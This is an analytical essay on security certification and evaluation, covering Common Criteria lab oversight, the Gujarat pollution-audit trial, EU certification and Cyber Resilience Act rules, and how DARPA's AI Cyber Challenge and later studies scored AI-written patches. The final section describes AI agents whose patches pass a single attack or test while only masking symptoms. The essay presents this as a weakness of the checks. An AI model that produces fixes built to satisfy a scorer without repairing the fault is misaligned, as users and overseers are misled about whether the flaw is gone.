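National authorities license Common Criteria laboratories and review their work because the standard's designers expected vendors to look for lenient ones. In the United States, NIST's accreditation programme inspects a laboratory before accrediting it and about every two years afterwards.

Government review gives laboratories a reason to work carefully. *SoK* describes evaluators keeping a network recording and screenshots for each of hundreds of tests, so that a sceptical reviewer can reconstruct what happened. These records let a reviewer spot a skipped test or a result from the wrong version. But a reviewer is unlikely to notice a flaw that nobody tested for, and Infineon's chips passed government review with the ROCA flaw in them.

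The strongest sanction is to withdraw a laboratory's licence. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, no matter how many flaws people had found in the products it passed, and Murdoch and colleagues still knew of none in 2012. Authorities have reason to hesitate, because a withdrawal casts doubt on every certificate that rests on the laboratory's work and may send business abroad.

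Anderson and Fuloria give an example from the late 1990s, when European governments were negotiating standards for digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. The British and German governments considered the French proposals insecure. The French wrote a Protection Profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could then accept the profile or challenge a laboratory it had licensed, and it accepted.

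The payment terminals are a poor test of these safeguards, because APACS bypassed most of them.

### The trial in Gujarat

Better evidence on who should pay comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many factories there have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. The rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

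Plants nevertheless paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. In the other, they made these changes:

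- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more (52,500 rupees) and the least accurate less (35,000).

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the existing system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty between the two groups.

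| Result | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random assignment and central payment |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |
| Reported soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated soot and dust readings in that range | 19% | 14% |

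Under the existing system, auditors had evidently made up many readings just below the limit. The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them, as the last two rows show. Firms that worked in both groups at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the plants assigned to them than at plants in the other group, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

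About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants with assigned auditors was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants in the other group, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

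Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports that Gujarat's regulator reformed the system in 2015 and made random assignment compulsory. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new rules require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

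### What carries over to security laboratories

The trial shows that the same examiners can report differently when someone else chooses and pays them, and that licences and a limit on consecutive audits may not be enough to keep them honest. Security laboratories may well be more honest than Gujarat's auditors, because a certification authority reviews each evaluation, whereas Gujarat's regulator had largely stopped taking the audits seriously.

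An authority could collect fees from vendors and assign the laboratories itself. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because evaluating a smart-card chip requires equipment and skills that few laboratories have. A flat fee would also work poorly for security products, since a chip takes far more work to evaluate than a simple network switch.

Repeating the work is less useful in security than in pollution auditing. An engineer can measure a factory's pollution ten days after the auditor did and get a comparable number. A second laboratory can repeat a prescribed test, such as whether a device rejects a forged certificate, and catch a first laboratory that never ran it. But it has no comparable way to confirm that no unknown flaws remain. Gujarat's auditors reported compliance where an ordinary measurement would have shown a violation, while the laboratories that passed Infineon's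 library probably did not know about its flaw. Better pay might fund a longer search, which would help in cases like US profile evaluations, where the depth of the vulnerability survey depends on how much time the evaluator has left.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A certification authority could plant flaws in a product and count how many a laboratory finds. The count would measure skill as well as honesty, but only for the kinds of flaw the authority knows how to plant. A developer could check an AI system's scorer in the same way, with the same limit.

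Drimer and colleagues proposed paying outsiders to find flaws instead. Anyone who found a vulnerability in an evaluated product that the public had to rely on would receive $10,000 for a product evaluated at EAL3 and $100,000 for one at EAL4. The authority that licensed the laboratory would pay, so careless laboratories would cost their own regulator money. The authority could test each claim by repeating the attack, but it would have a financial reason to reject claims. With an attack like EUCLEAK, whose score is open to dispute, it could argue that the chip had met its requirement and refuse to pay.

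## Flaws found after certification, and the European rules on them

The chips, terminals and random number generators described so far became well known because attacks on them worked. Such cases can't show how common flaws are among certified products, or whether stricter evaluation makes them rarer. To find out, Janovsky and colleagues used their sec-certs tool to try to match every Common Criteria certificate to publicly recorded flaws. The European Union has since written rules for what a vendor must do when a flaw appears in a certified product.

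### Matching certificates to recorded flaws

The official Common Criteria site listed 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones. The researchers collected the public documents, more than 10,000 files, and used 472 search patterns to extract details such as levels, requirements and certificate numbers.

The flaws came from NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which adds details to CVE records. For each CVE, the database lists the affected products in a fixed format, with fields for vendor, product and version. Common Criteria certificates have no such product record, so a program had to match each certificate to a product record using the certificate's title.

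The program considered a record only if the vendor was the same, the product name had at least four characters, and the first two parts of the version number agreed. It then accepted the record if few characters had to be inserted or deleted to turn one name into the other, after allowing for differences in word order. A certificate for version 5.1.2 of a product could therefore match a record for version 5.1. The researchers reasoned that a flaw in 5.1 probably also affects 5.1.2. That is often true, but vendors also release versions like 5.1.2 to fix flaws in 5.1.

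Two of the researchers checked the program's matches by hand for 100 randomly chosen certificates. They found that 89 percent of the matches were correct and that 81 of the certificates had no wrong matches. With a stricter threshold, the program would have made fewer wrong matches but missed many more true ones.

The program found a product record for 684 certificates, or 13 percent. It linked 362 certificates (88 active and 274 archived) to at least one vulnerability, which is about 7 percent of all certificates but roughly half of those with a product record. The study shows very little about the 87 percent without a record. A certified product may lack a record because nobody has reported a flaw in it, or because the vendor gave it a different name on the certificate.

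The program linked only 23 certificates for smart cards and chips to a vulnerability, 16 to ROCA and 7 to the flaw in the chip of Google's Titan key. Janovsky and colleagues concluded that the smart-card industry doesn't report flaws mainly through the CVE database, and left these products out of the rest of the analysis. The remaining results therefore don't cover the products that evaluators usually examine most thoroughly.

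### Before and after the certification date

About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date, and the rest before it. In November 2026 Mariia Bakhtina, who works on the project, told Help Net Security that this is one reason to treat a certificate as an assessment of the product at one point in time.

A laboratory cannot look up a flaw that nobody has published, so the 59 percent do not by themselves show careless work. The study also does not show how many of them contradict a certificate. The program treats every part of a product as if it were inside the target of evaluation, so it would count the keypad lock's phone-app flaw the same way as the star-and-hash flaw. Janovsky and colleagues concede that this is technically an error, but argue that it generally matches what users expect a certificate to cover.

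The 41 percent are harder to explain, because even at the lowest grade of vulnerability analysis evaluators have to search public sources for known flaws. The vendor may have patched these flaws before the evaluation, or the flaws may lie outside the target. Some of the matches will be wrong, especially where the certified version was the one with the fix. The laboratory may also have missed some published flaws. The public documents seldom show which explanation applies.

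Publicly known flaws also seem to have had little effect on how long certificates lasted. The researchers found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, which they took as a sign that somebody had ended them early. Only two of the 43 were for products with a recorded vulnerability. The types of flaw were ordinary. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, were the most common, followed by failures to check input. The eight most common types in an earlier study of open-source projects were all among the top fifteen for certified products.

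### Do higher levels go with fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues then compared each certificate's requirements with the number of vulnerabilities that became public while the certificate was valid, and with their average severity on the usual scale from 0 to 10. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same products. The correlation is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. A negative number in the table means stricter requirements went with fewer or milder vulnerabilities.

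| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Configuration management, capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management, scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |
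| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The researchers overstate the correlations with severity by calling them strong. Squaring −0.28 gives about 0.08, so a product's level accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in how products rank by severity. The level has practically no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities.

That second result is weaker than it seems, because the calculation for EAL covers 2,927 certificates but the program had found a product record for only 684. At least 2,243 certificates, about three quarters, must have counted as having no vulnerabilities because there was no record to look up. So many artificial zeros could easily hide a real difference between levels. The severity figures avoid this problem, since a product without recorded vulnerabilities has no average severity, but they rest on 362 certificates at most.

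The number of CVEs also depends on how many people look for flaws, and popular products attract far more scrutiny than obscure ones. The row for flaw remediation, the requirement behind the plus in Windows 2000's rating, probably shows a related effect. Products with stricter flaw remediation had slightly more recorded vulnerabilities, most likely because their vendors collect and publish reports, which adds to the count. Janovsky and colleagues reported finding no positive association, but they tested only for negative ones.

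Even the correlation with severity does not show that evaluation made the products better. Vendors choose their own level, and a well-organised company will find a high level easier to reach and would probably have written better code than its competitors even without evaluation. The figures for configuration management, among the highest in the table, fit this explanation. Keeping track of every version of the code and documents removes few flaws directly, but it is a good sign that the developer is well organised. A trial like the one in Gujarat, with levels assigned at random, could separate the effect of evaluation from the effect of which vendors apply for it.

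Bakhtina said that products evaluated at higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities but not noticeably fewer, so a higher level "helps a bit". She stressed that the matches are only indicative and that people should verify them. She also reported that vendors like having a page on the project's website but are less happy when it lists possible vulnerabilities beside their certificate.

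### Keeping a certificate after a patch

Vendors can extend a Common Criteria certificate to a patched version through a procedure called assurance continuity. The vendor writes an impact analysis report that describes each change and its effect on security. The authority then decides whether the changes are minor or major. For minor changes, it publishes a short maintenance report and the certificate carries over to the new version. For major changes, a laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results that still apply.

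Most vendors did not use the procedure around 2012. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier's *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* found that only 22 percent of certified products were under maintenance, or about 15 percent excluding chips and smart cards. The paper also checked the National Vulnerability Database by hand for databases certified at EAL4+. A quarter of those under maintenance had a known vulnerability, compared with 85 percent of the others. For operating systems under maintenance the figure was 22 percent, and the paper gives no figure for those not under maintenance.

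The gap between the databases is striking, but it probably rests on very few products. Elsewhere in the study, Kaluvuri and colleagues compare the requirements of databases at about the same level in a chart with only 13 entries. Age could also explain some of the gap, if vendors mainly maintained certificates for their newest versions, in which people had had less time to find flaws. The researchers did not claim that the flaws affected the evaluated configuration. Janovsky and colleagues covered far more products but did not repeat this comparison, so the result still needs a larger test.

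Kaluvuri and colleagues thought that because maintenance was rarely used, vendors had to choose between a fix and a certificate, as users of validated OpenSSL modules do. They expected vendors to choose the fix.

Janovsky and colleagues searched for maintenance updates issued after a vulnerability in the certified product had become public, and read the 25 they found. In one, the vendor had changed the manual "to ensure a vulnerable feature, which is disabled by default, remains disabled". The flaw apparently stayed in the product, and customers had to avoid switching the feature on. Another vendor used an update three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified. In several other cases, the vendor argued that the vulnerabilities were outside the target of evaluation and gave its reasons in the confidential impact analysis report.

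The vendors may have been right about the target in every case, but outsiders can't check, and arguing that a flaw is out of scope costs a vendor much less than repairing it. Janovsky and colleagues recommend that authorities publish the impact analysis reports, list by number every vulnerability considered, and state why a certificate ended. The researchers chose these 25 updates because a flaw had appeared, so the sample shows how vendors deal with flaws but not how often flaws occur.

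### The EUCC

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created the EUCC, a Common Criteria scheme for the European Union. It has applied since 27 February 2025 and replaces the member states' national schemes.

The EUCC has two levels. "Substantial" corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and "high" to AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. The high level is very broad, with a limit that ranges from 21 to 31 points on the points table for smart cards. Vendors who put the scheme's label on a product must therefore also print the AVA_VAN grade. They may not mark extra requirements with a plus sign, as Microsoft did with Windows 2000, but must list them.

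#### What a vendor must do about a flaw

A vendor who learns of a possible vulnerability in a certified product must record it and analyse its impact. Where the method applies, the vendor calculates the attack potential in points, as an evaluator would. If an attack takes more effort than the product's grade requires it to withstand, the vulnerability counts as "residual". The certificate then remains valid, and the vendor only has to monitor the flaw. Otherwise the vendor must propose a repair, and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no repair is possible, the body must withdraw the certificate.

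Whether a vendor must repair a flaw to keep its certificate can therefore depend on a disputed score like EUCLEAK's. At 24 points Infineon would have to repair the flaw or lose the certificate, but at 32 it could keep the certificate without changing anything.

The vendor makes this calculation first, and has to report to the authorities only if its own analysis shows a likely effect on the certificate. This creates a conflict of interest much like the one that arises when vendors choose and pay their laboratories. The certification body can ask for the information, and national authorities must check at least 4 percent of certificates each year. If they checked only that minimum and chose at random, a certificate would have less than a one in five chance of being checked during a normal five-year life, though in practice they choose partly by risk.

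The vendor of a component must also warn holders of certificates for products built on it. With ROCA, Infineon would have had to warn the makers of certified cards that contained its library. It would not have had to warn the governments that bought the cards, so Estonia could still have depended on its supplier to pass on the warning.

#### Suspension and withdrawal

If a vendor neglects its duties on vulnerabilities, the certification body gives it up to 30 days to act. If the vendor does not act in time, the body suspends or withdraws the certificate, and it must withdraw the certificate if the vendor keeps breaking the rules. The body can also suspend a certificate while it waits for a repair. A suspension lasts up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend it to a year in total. During a suspension, the vendor must stop advertising the product as certified and tell buyers the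 reason for the suspension, unless telling them would create a risk.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes whether each certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired. This gives buyers part of what Janovsky and colleagues asked for. But the article on publishing vulnerabilities after a certificate is withdrawn covers only those that are publicly known and repaired. A list of the flaws the vendor never repaired would be more useful to people who still own the product.

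#### Patches under the EUCC

A vendor promises that the products it sells under a certificate are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined. The European Commission allows vendors to have their patching procedure evaluated along with the product so that they can still release patches. If a confirmed vulnerability has critical effects, a vendor whose procedure has been evaluated can release the patch immediately and must give it to the laboratory within five working days. A major change that fixes a less serious vulnerability must go through an ordinary review of the certificate.

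An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), defines a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate. Its introduction gives the repair of an exploitable vulnerability as an example, so a laboratory should evaluate the product again after such a repair. This makes it harder for vendors to treat serious flaws as routine maintenance, but it also gives them a new reason to argue that a flaw isn't exploitable, since they can then avoid paying for another evaluation.

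The same amendment requires ENISA to publish the Security Target for each certificate. Certification bodies must also describe in their reports any threats that the product's evaluated functions do not counter, if users are likely to care about them. Such a warning would have helped buyers of the certified network camera, whose Security Target assumed a trusted network.

### "Without known exploitable vulnerabilities"

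A vendor can avoid the EUCC by not applying for a certificate, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers nearly all software and hardware on the EU market that connects to a device or network. The Act exempts some products that have their own rules, such as aircraft equipment certified under EU aviation law.

Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces the Act's central requirements. Manufacturers must make their products available "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", on the basis of a risk assessment and "where applicable". A manufacturer who thinks a requirement does not apply must justify this in the product's technical documentation.

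#### Known

The word "known" makes the requirement enforceable, because a manufacturer can list a product's components and look them up in a public database, and an inspector can repeat the search and get much the same answer. It also removes the hardest part of the claim, which is that the product has no undiscovered flaws. A product with a hundred undiscovered flaws satisfies the requirement, but it may stop doing so when someone publishes one of them, even though its code hasn't changed.

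On its own, the wording would also favour manufacturers who don't look for flaws, since they would know of fewer to fix. The European Union tries to prevent this by also requiring manufacturers to assess the risks of each product and keep that assessment up to date, take due care when they build in other people's components, and give outsiders a contact point for reporting vulnerabilities.

The Act defines 51 terms but not "known", so it is not obvious whose knowledge counts. The natural reading seems to be that a manufacturer's own knowledge is enough. If so, a company in the position of Infineon, which knew of ROCA eight months before the public did, could not keep selling the unrepaired product during those months. The keypad lock is a harder case, because a court might have to decide whether the company knew of an opening that its own developer had forgotten.

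#### Exploitable

A vulnerability is exploitable under the Act if an adversary could effectively use it "under practical operational conditions". This spares manufacturers a lot of work on flaws that nobody can use in their products. For example, if a product contains a version of OpenSSL with the known flaw in reading lists of revoked certificates, but never reads such a list, nobody can use the flaw in that product.

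Other cases are more debatable. Manufacturers might disagree about whether the conditions for an attack like EUCLEAK are practical. The EUCC has a points table for such disputes, but the Act's definition has no score or threshold. OpenSSL and the US agency CISA disagreed widely about how serious one memory flaw was, even though both had good information and neither was trying to sell the product.

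#### A wider boundary

The Act gives manufacturers less freedom to choose what is assessed than the Common Criteria does. They must assess a product for its intended purpose and any use they can reasonably foresee, and include the remote services it needs to function. The maker of the keypad lock could not leave out the Bluetooth connection that nearly every customer uses. The Act lists smart door locks among the products that need a stricter assessment.

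Under these rules, the phone-app flaw would bar the lock from sale once the maker knew of it, even though it did not affect the lock's security certificate. The star-and-hash flaw made the certificate false from the first day, but the lock could lawfully stay on sale as long as nobody knew of the flaw.

#### Reporting and later duties

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to ENISA and a national response team. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

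The duty to report a flaw applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Estonian officials found no sign of identity theft through ROCA, and Yubico knew of no attack on its flawed FIPS keys, so on that evidence neither flaw would have required a report. Manufacturers and researchers can still report such flaws voluntarily.

The reports could eventually provide better data than CVE counts, especially for smart cards, whose makers rarely use the CVE database. ENISA does not have to publish anything about an individual flaw until a fix or workaround exists. It then adds the flaw to a European database in agreement with the manufacturer. Its first report on trends, which goes to a group of national authorities, is due by September 2028.

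Most of the Act's other duties, including the rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities, apply from 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years after a product goes on sale, or for as long as people are likely to use it if that is shorter. They must also keep each security update available for at least ten years. A vendor would find it hard to meet these duties if it left a certified version unchanged for five years, as happened with Windows 2000 with service pack 3, rather than patching it and having the certificate updated.

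According to the Act's text in Prighter's *Recital 82*, the Commission should be able to specify when an EUCC certificate creates a presumption that a product meets some or all of the Act's requirements. Such a certificate may also free the manufacturer from a separate outside assessment of those requirements. The Commission would have to word this carefully, because a manufacturer can still draw a narrow boundary in a Security Target. If a certificate for a lock with Bluetooth switched off counted as evidence for the whole lock, the phone app would again go unexamined.

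## How AI-written patches are scored: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final in the summer of 2025, and the top three won a combined $8.5 million. The finalists' systems worked on open-source programs such as curl and Wireshark for about 143 hours, and the organisers had to decide which of roughly 200 patches deserved points.

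A poorly designed scoring formula can reward weak defence. According to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a competitor in DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded that it would have placed third. In AIxCC the same entry would have scored zero, because teams earned points only for what they submitted.

### The scoring formula

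The organisers planted 63 flaws in 48 scored projects, which were versions of 24 real programs. They modelled most of them on flaws people had already found. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) counts something as a flaw only if an attacker's input can make the program crash. ROCA and the timing leaks in smart cards would not have counted, because they do not crash the chip.

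A system could earn points in four ways:

- up to 2 points for an input that triggers a flaw
- up to 6 points for a patch
- up to 1 point for judging whether a report of a flaw, sent by the organisers, is correct
- up to 7 points for a "bundle" that links an attack, a patch and a report about the same flaw, with a deduction if the links are wrong

Attacks, patches and judgements lose value steadily over time, down to half at the deadline. The score for one project is then

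score = *A* × (attacks + patches + judgements + bundles)

*A* = 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>4</sup>

where *r* is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate.

Suppose a project is open for eight hours and a system submits a working attack after two. With three quarters of the time left, the attack keeps 87.5 percent of its value and earns 1.75 points. The system's first patch fails to stop the attack, but its second, submitted at the four-hour mark, succeeds and earns 75 percent of 6, or 4.5 points. At that moment the organisers send a report of the flaw, which the system correctly confirms two hours later for 0.75 points. Finally, the system bundles the attack, the working patch and the report, which earns half the points for the attack and the patch plus a bonus of 3, or 6.125. The sum is 13.125. Four of the five submissions were accurate, so *A* is 1 − 0.2<sup>4</sup> = 0.9984 and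 the score is 13.10.

The failed first patch lowered the system's score by 0.02 points. Six failed patches would have lowered it by 1.7, so the formula allows a lot of guessing. The verdict on the second patch mattered far more, because a rejection would have removed the 4.5 points and added a deduction for the bundle, leaving the system with a score of 1.41. Training a system on this formula would therefore mainly train it to get patches accepted.

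### What a patch had to pass

The organisers first applied the patch, compiled the program and ran its functional tests to check that it still worked normally. After the deadline, they ran every known attack on the flaw against the patched program, including their own attacks and those of all seven teams. A patch earned nothing unless it stopped all of them.

Pooling the attacks was a clear improvement on replaying one. Under DARPA's rules, though, the teams aimed their attacks at the unpatched program. They earned no points for studying a rival's patch and looking for a way around it, as a real attacker would. *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), by the maintainer of curl, instead describes a contest in which rivals could try to find flaws in each other's patches.

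The rules also banned patches that only hide a problem. For example, deleting every instruction that releases memory stops a program from releasing the same memory twice, but the program would then gradually use up the computer's memory. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers enforced such rules by checking the submitted patches by hand after the competition.

An accepted patch shows only that the submitted attacks no longer crash the program, the functional tests still pass, and a reviewer saw nothing wrong. It does not establish that the flaw is gone or that a similar attack would fail. The assessment is limited to the inputs somebody tried, but unlike a vendor writing a Security Target, the party being assessed does not set that limit.

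### Results of the final

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA says the systems patched 68 percent of the flaws they identified, but 43 is 68 percent of the 63 flaws planted and 80 percent of the 54 found. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2026), a study of the final by Cen Zhang and others, some of them competitors and organisers, gives higher counts of 25 real flaws found and 12 patched.

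| Team | Score | Patches counted | Accurate patches | Points lost to inaccuracy | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 84% | 0.4 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79% | 0.6 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 32% | 16.3 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23% | 13.5 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% | 0.1 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75% | 0.3 | $39,800 |
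| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33% | 1.1 | $7,800 |

More than two thirds of Theori's patches counted as inaccurate. The penalty reduced its score by only about 7 percent, but that moved the team from second place to third. Scores also depended heavily on whether a system kept running. The performance of Trail of Bits and Theori declined partway through, probably because one version of Wireshark filled their disks with about a terabyte of compiled files.

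DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task but does not define a task. The spending in the table totals $355,500, or about $1,060 for each team on each scored project, so DARPA must have counted a team's work on one project as several tasks.

Because the organisers planted the flaws, they could also count the failures. The competitors missed 9 of the 63 planted flaws and left 20 of the 63 unpatched. No certification body can produce such figures, because it does not know how many flaws a product contains when the laboratory passes it. Even in AIxCC, nobody knows how many real flaws remain besides the 25.

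The result depends on which kinds of flaws the organisers chose, as it does when flaws are planted to test a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many mutated inputs until it crashes, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws without any AI. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow a complicated format.

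### Stronger tests of accepted patches

Many researchers accept a patch on less evidence than AIxCC required. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), an AI system patched 23 flaws. The researchers checked that each attack worked before the patch, failed after it, and worked again once the patch was removed. All 23 patches passed, but the researchers caution that the check does not measure whether a patch is correct in general. Three other groups have measured how much such checks miss.

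#### Expert review

Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and a simple agent called MultiRetrieval, the planted flaws from the final and a working attack on each. They first checked automatically whether each patched program compiled, withstood the attack and passed its functional tests. Two experts then read the patches that passed and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38 percent) and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (46 percent).

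Some of the rejected patches treated only the symptom. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, the agent capped the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. Others caused problems that the functional tests didn't cover. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours, and another introduced a memory leak.

The study also describes 16 to 21 percent of the patches from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits as semantically incorrect. These figures match the share of each team's patches that the competition counted as inaccurate, so they seem to cover bad patches that the scorer caught, not ones it let through.

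#### More attacks and ordinary inputs

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents, including the systems of the top three AIxCC teams, on 213 flaws in 32 C and C++ projects. The best three agents stopped the original attack more than 97 percent of the time. When the researchers added more crashing inputs from a fuzzer, the pass rates fell to between 75 and 82 percent. The best agents passed about half the tasks when the patched programs also had to pass the projects' own tests and handle harmless inputs exactly as a correctly repaired version did.

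Testing patches against only the original attack inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83, averaged over all 11 agents. This means roughly 45 percent of the patches that passed that test failed the full one.

One of their examples comes from mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. When a program calls a function with up to 14 arguments, mruby's compiler stores them separately. With 15 or more, it packs them into a list. Because of a wrong constant, the compiler sometimes failed to pack 15 arguments. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated the first argument as a list and read memory it should not have. The developers corrected the constant. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash occurred to confirm that the first argument was a list.

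The agent's patch stopped the attack, but other functions in mruby that read arguments the same way still crashed. Worse, if the first argument was itself a list, it passed the check, and the program used the list's contents as if they were all 15 arguments. The program then gave a wrong answer without warning, where previously it had crashed.

Patches like this are common because the crash report shows an agent where the program failed, which may be far from the mistake. In an earlier benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent passed 97.3 percent of 300 tasks. Developers had repaired 92 of the flaws outside the functions named in the crash report, but in 64 percent of these cases the agent patched one of the named functions. Shen and colleagues chose only flaws of this kind for their own benchmark, so their failure rates are probably higher than for typical flaws.

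They also moved old flaws into newer versions of the code and changed the surrounding code, because agents may have seen the published fixes in training. On the earlier benchmark, a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own. DARPA avoided most of this problem by planting new flaws.

#### An AI attacker

In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written patches by attacking them, a step the AIxCC rules left out. One AI agent wrote an attack on a known flaw, a second patched the program until the attack failed, and the first then tried to get around the patch. Each successful attack went back to the patching agent, for up to four rounds. The researchers used 101 publicly recorded flaws in C, C++ and Java programs.

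With Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles, the attacker got around an apparently successful patch in 41 of the 101 runs. With three other models, it did so in 31 to 47 percent of runs. Some of these attacks may have been the old one in a different form, because the researchers told the agent to find a different attack but did not check that it had.

To test the patches independently, the researchers wrote 324 further attacks by hand and hid them from the agents. Each attack worked on the original program and failed against the developers' official repair. Patches that Haiku wrote in one pass blocked all the hidden attacks for 65 of the 101 flaws. The repeated attacks raised this to 76 and increased the average cost per flaw from $0.45 to $2.09.

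Other repair systems also produced patches that failed against the hidden attacks. LoopRepair, a published system, produced patches for 30 of 40 flaws and checked each patch against a single crashing input. Only 10 of those patches withstood every hidden attack.

| Patches from | What they had passed | Stronger test | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Zhang and colleagues) | One attack and functional tests | Two experts | 38% |
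| MultiRetrieval (Zhang and colleagues) | One attack and functional tests | Two experts | 46% |
| 11 agents (Shen and colleagues) | One attack | More attacks, harmless inputs, unit tests | About 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Iranmanesh and colleagues) | One attack | AI attacker, up to four rounds | 41% |
| LoopRepair (Iranmanesh and colleagues) | One crashing input | Hidden attacks written by people | About two thirds |

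The studies used different flaws, agents and definitions of failure, so the similar percentages are partly a coincidence. Still, in every row more than a third of the patches that passed the simple check were flawed.

#### Patches written by people

Human developers make the same mistakes. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites a finding that about 12 percent of security patches are defective. About 7 percent of all patches fail to remove the flaw completely, and 5 percent introduce a new one.

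A deliberate search for remaining attacks gave a less favorable result than that figure, which looks much better than the ones in the table. For 40 of their 101 flaws, Iranmanesh and colleagues found at least one attack that still worked after the official repair. They regard these as candidate gaps, because the official repair cannot be used to confirm that they matter for security. Developers later closed 14 of the gaps, one of them nine and a half years after the original repair.

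One of the gaps was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could contain a file whose name made the library write it outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the path of that folder. If the folder was /tmp/x/target, the check rejected a file that would land in /tmp/x but accepted one in the neighbouring folder /tmp/x/target_EVIL, because that path begins with the same characters. The developers corrected the check in 2025. Replaying the original attack would not have revealed the mistake, because the 2016 repair did stop that attack.

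### Sound patches that a scorer rejects

Stricter tests catch more bad patches, but they can also reject good ones. Shen and colleagues require a patched program to produce the same results as their reference repair on harmless input. This requirement caught errors like the one in mruby, but it would also fail an equally safe patch that differed from the reference in a way users wouldn't mind.

The AIxCC rule required a patch to stop every attack on the same flaw, so it could also go wrong if attacks on different flaws were grouped together. One program in the final, shadowsocks, had five planted flaws of the same type at different lines of one large function. Several teams' tools mistook them for a single flaw. A scorer that made this mistake would reject a perfect repair of the first flaw because it didn't stop attacks on the other four.

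DARPA also counted duplicate patches as inaccurate even if they worked, because maintainers do not want to review the same repair repeatedly. The accuracy figures therefore reflect duplication as well as correctness. Patches that compiled but failed the functional tests did not count against accuracy, because developers routinely revise a patch after a failed test.

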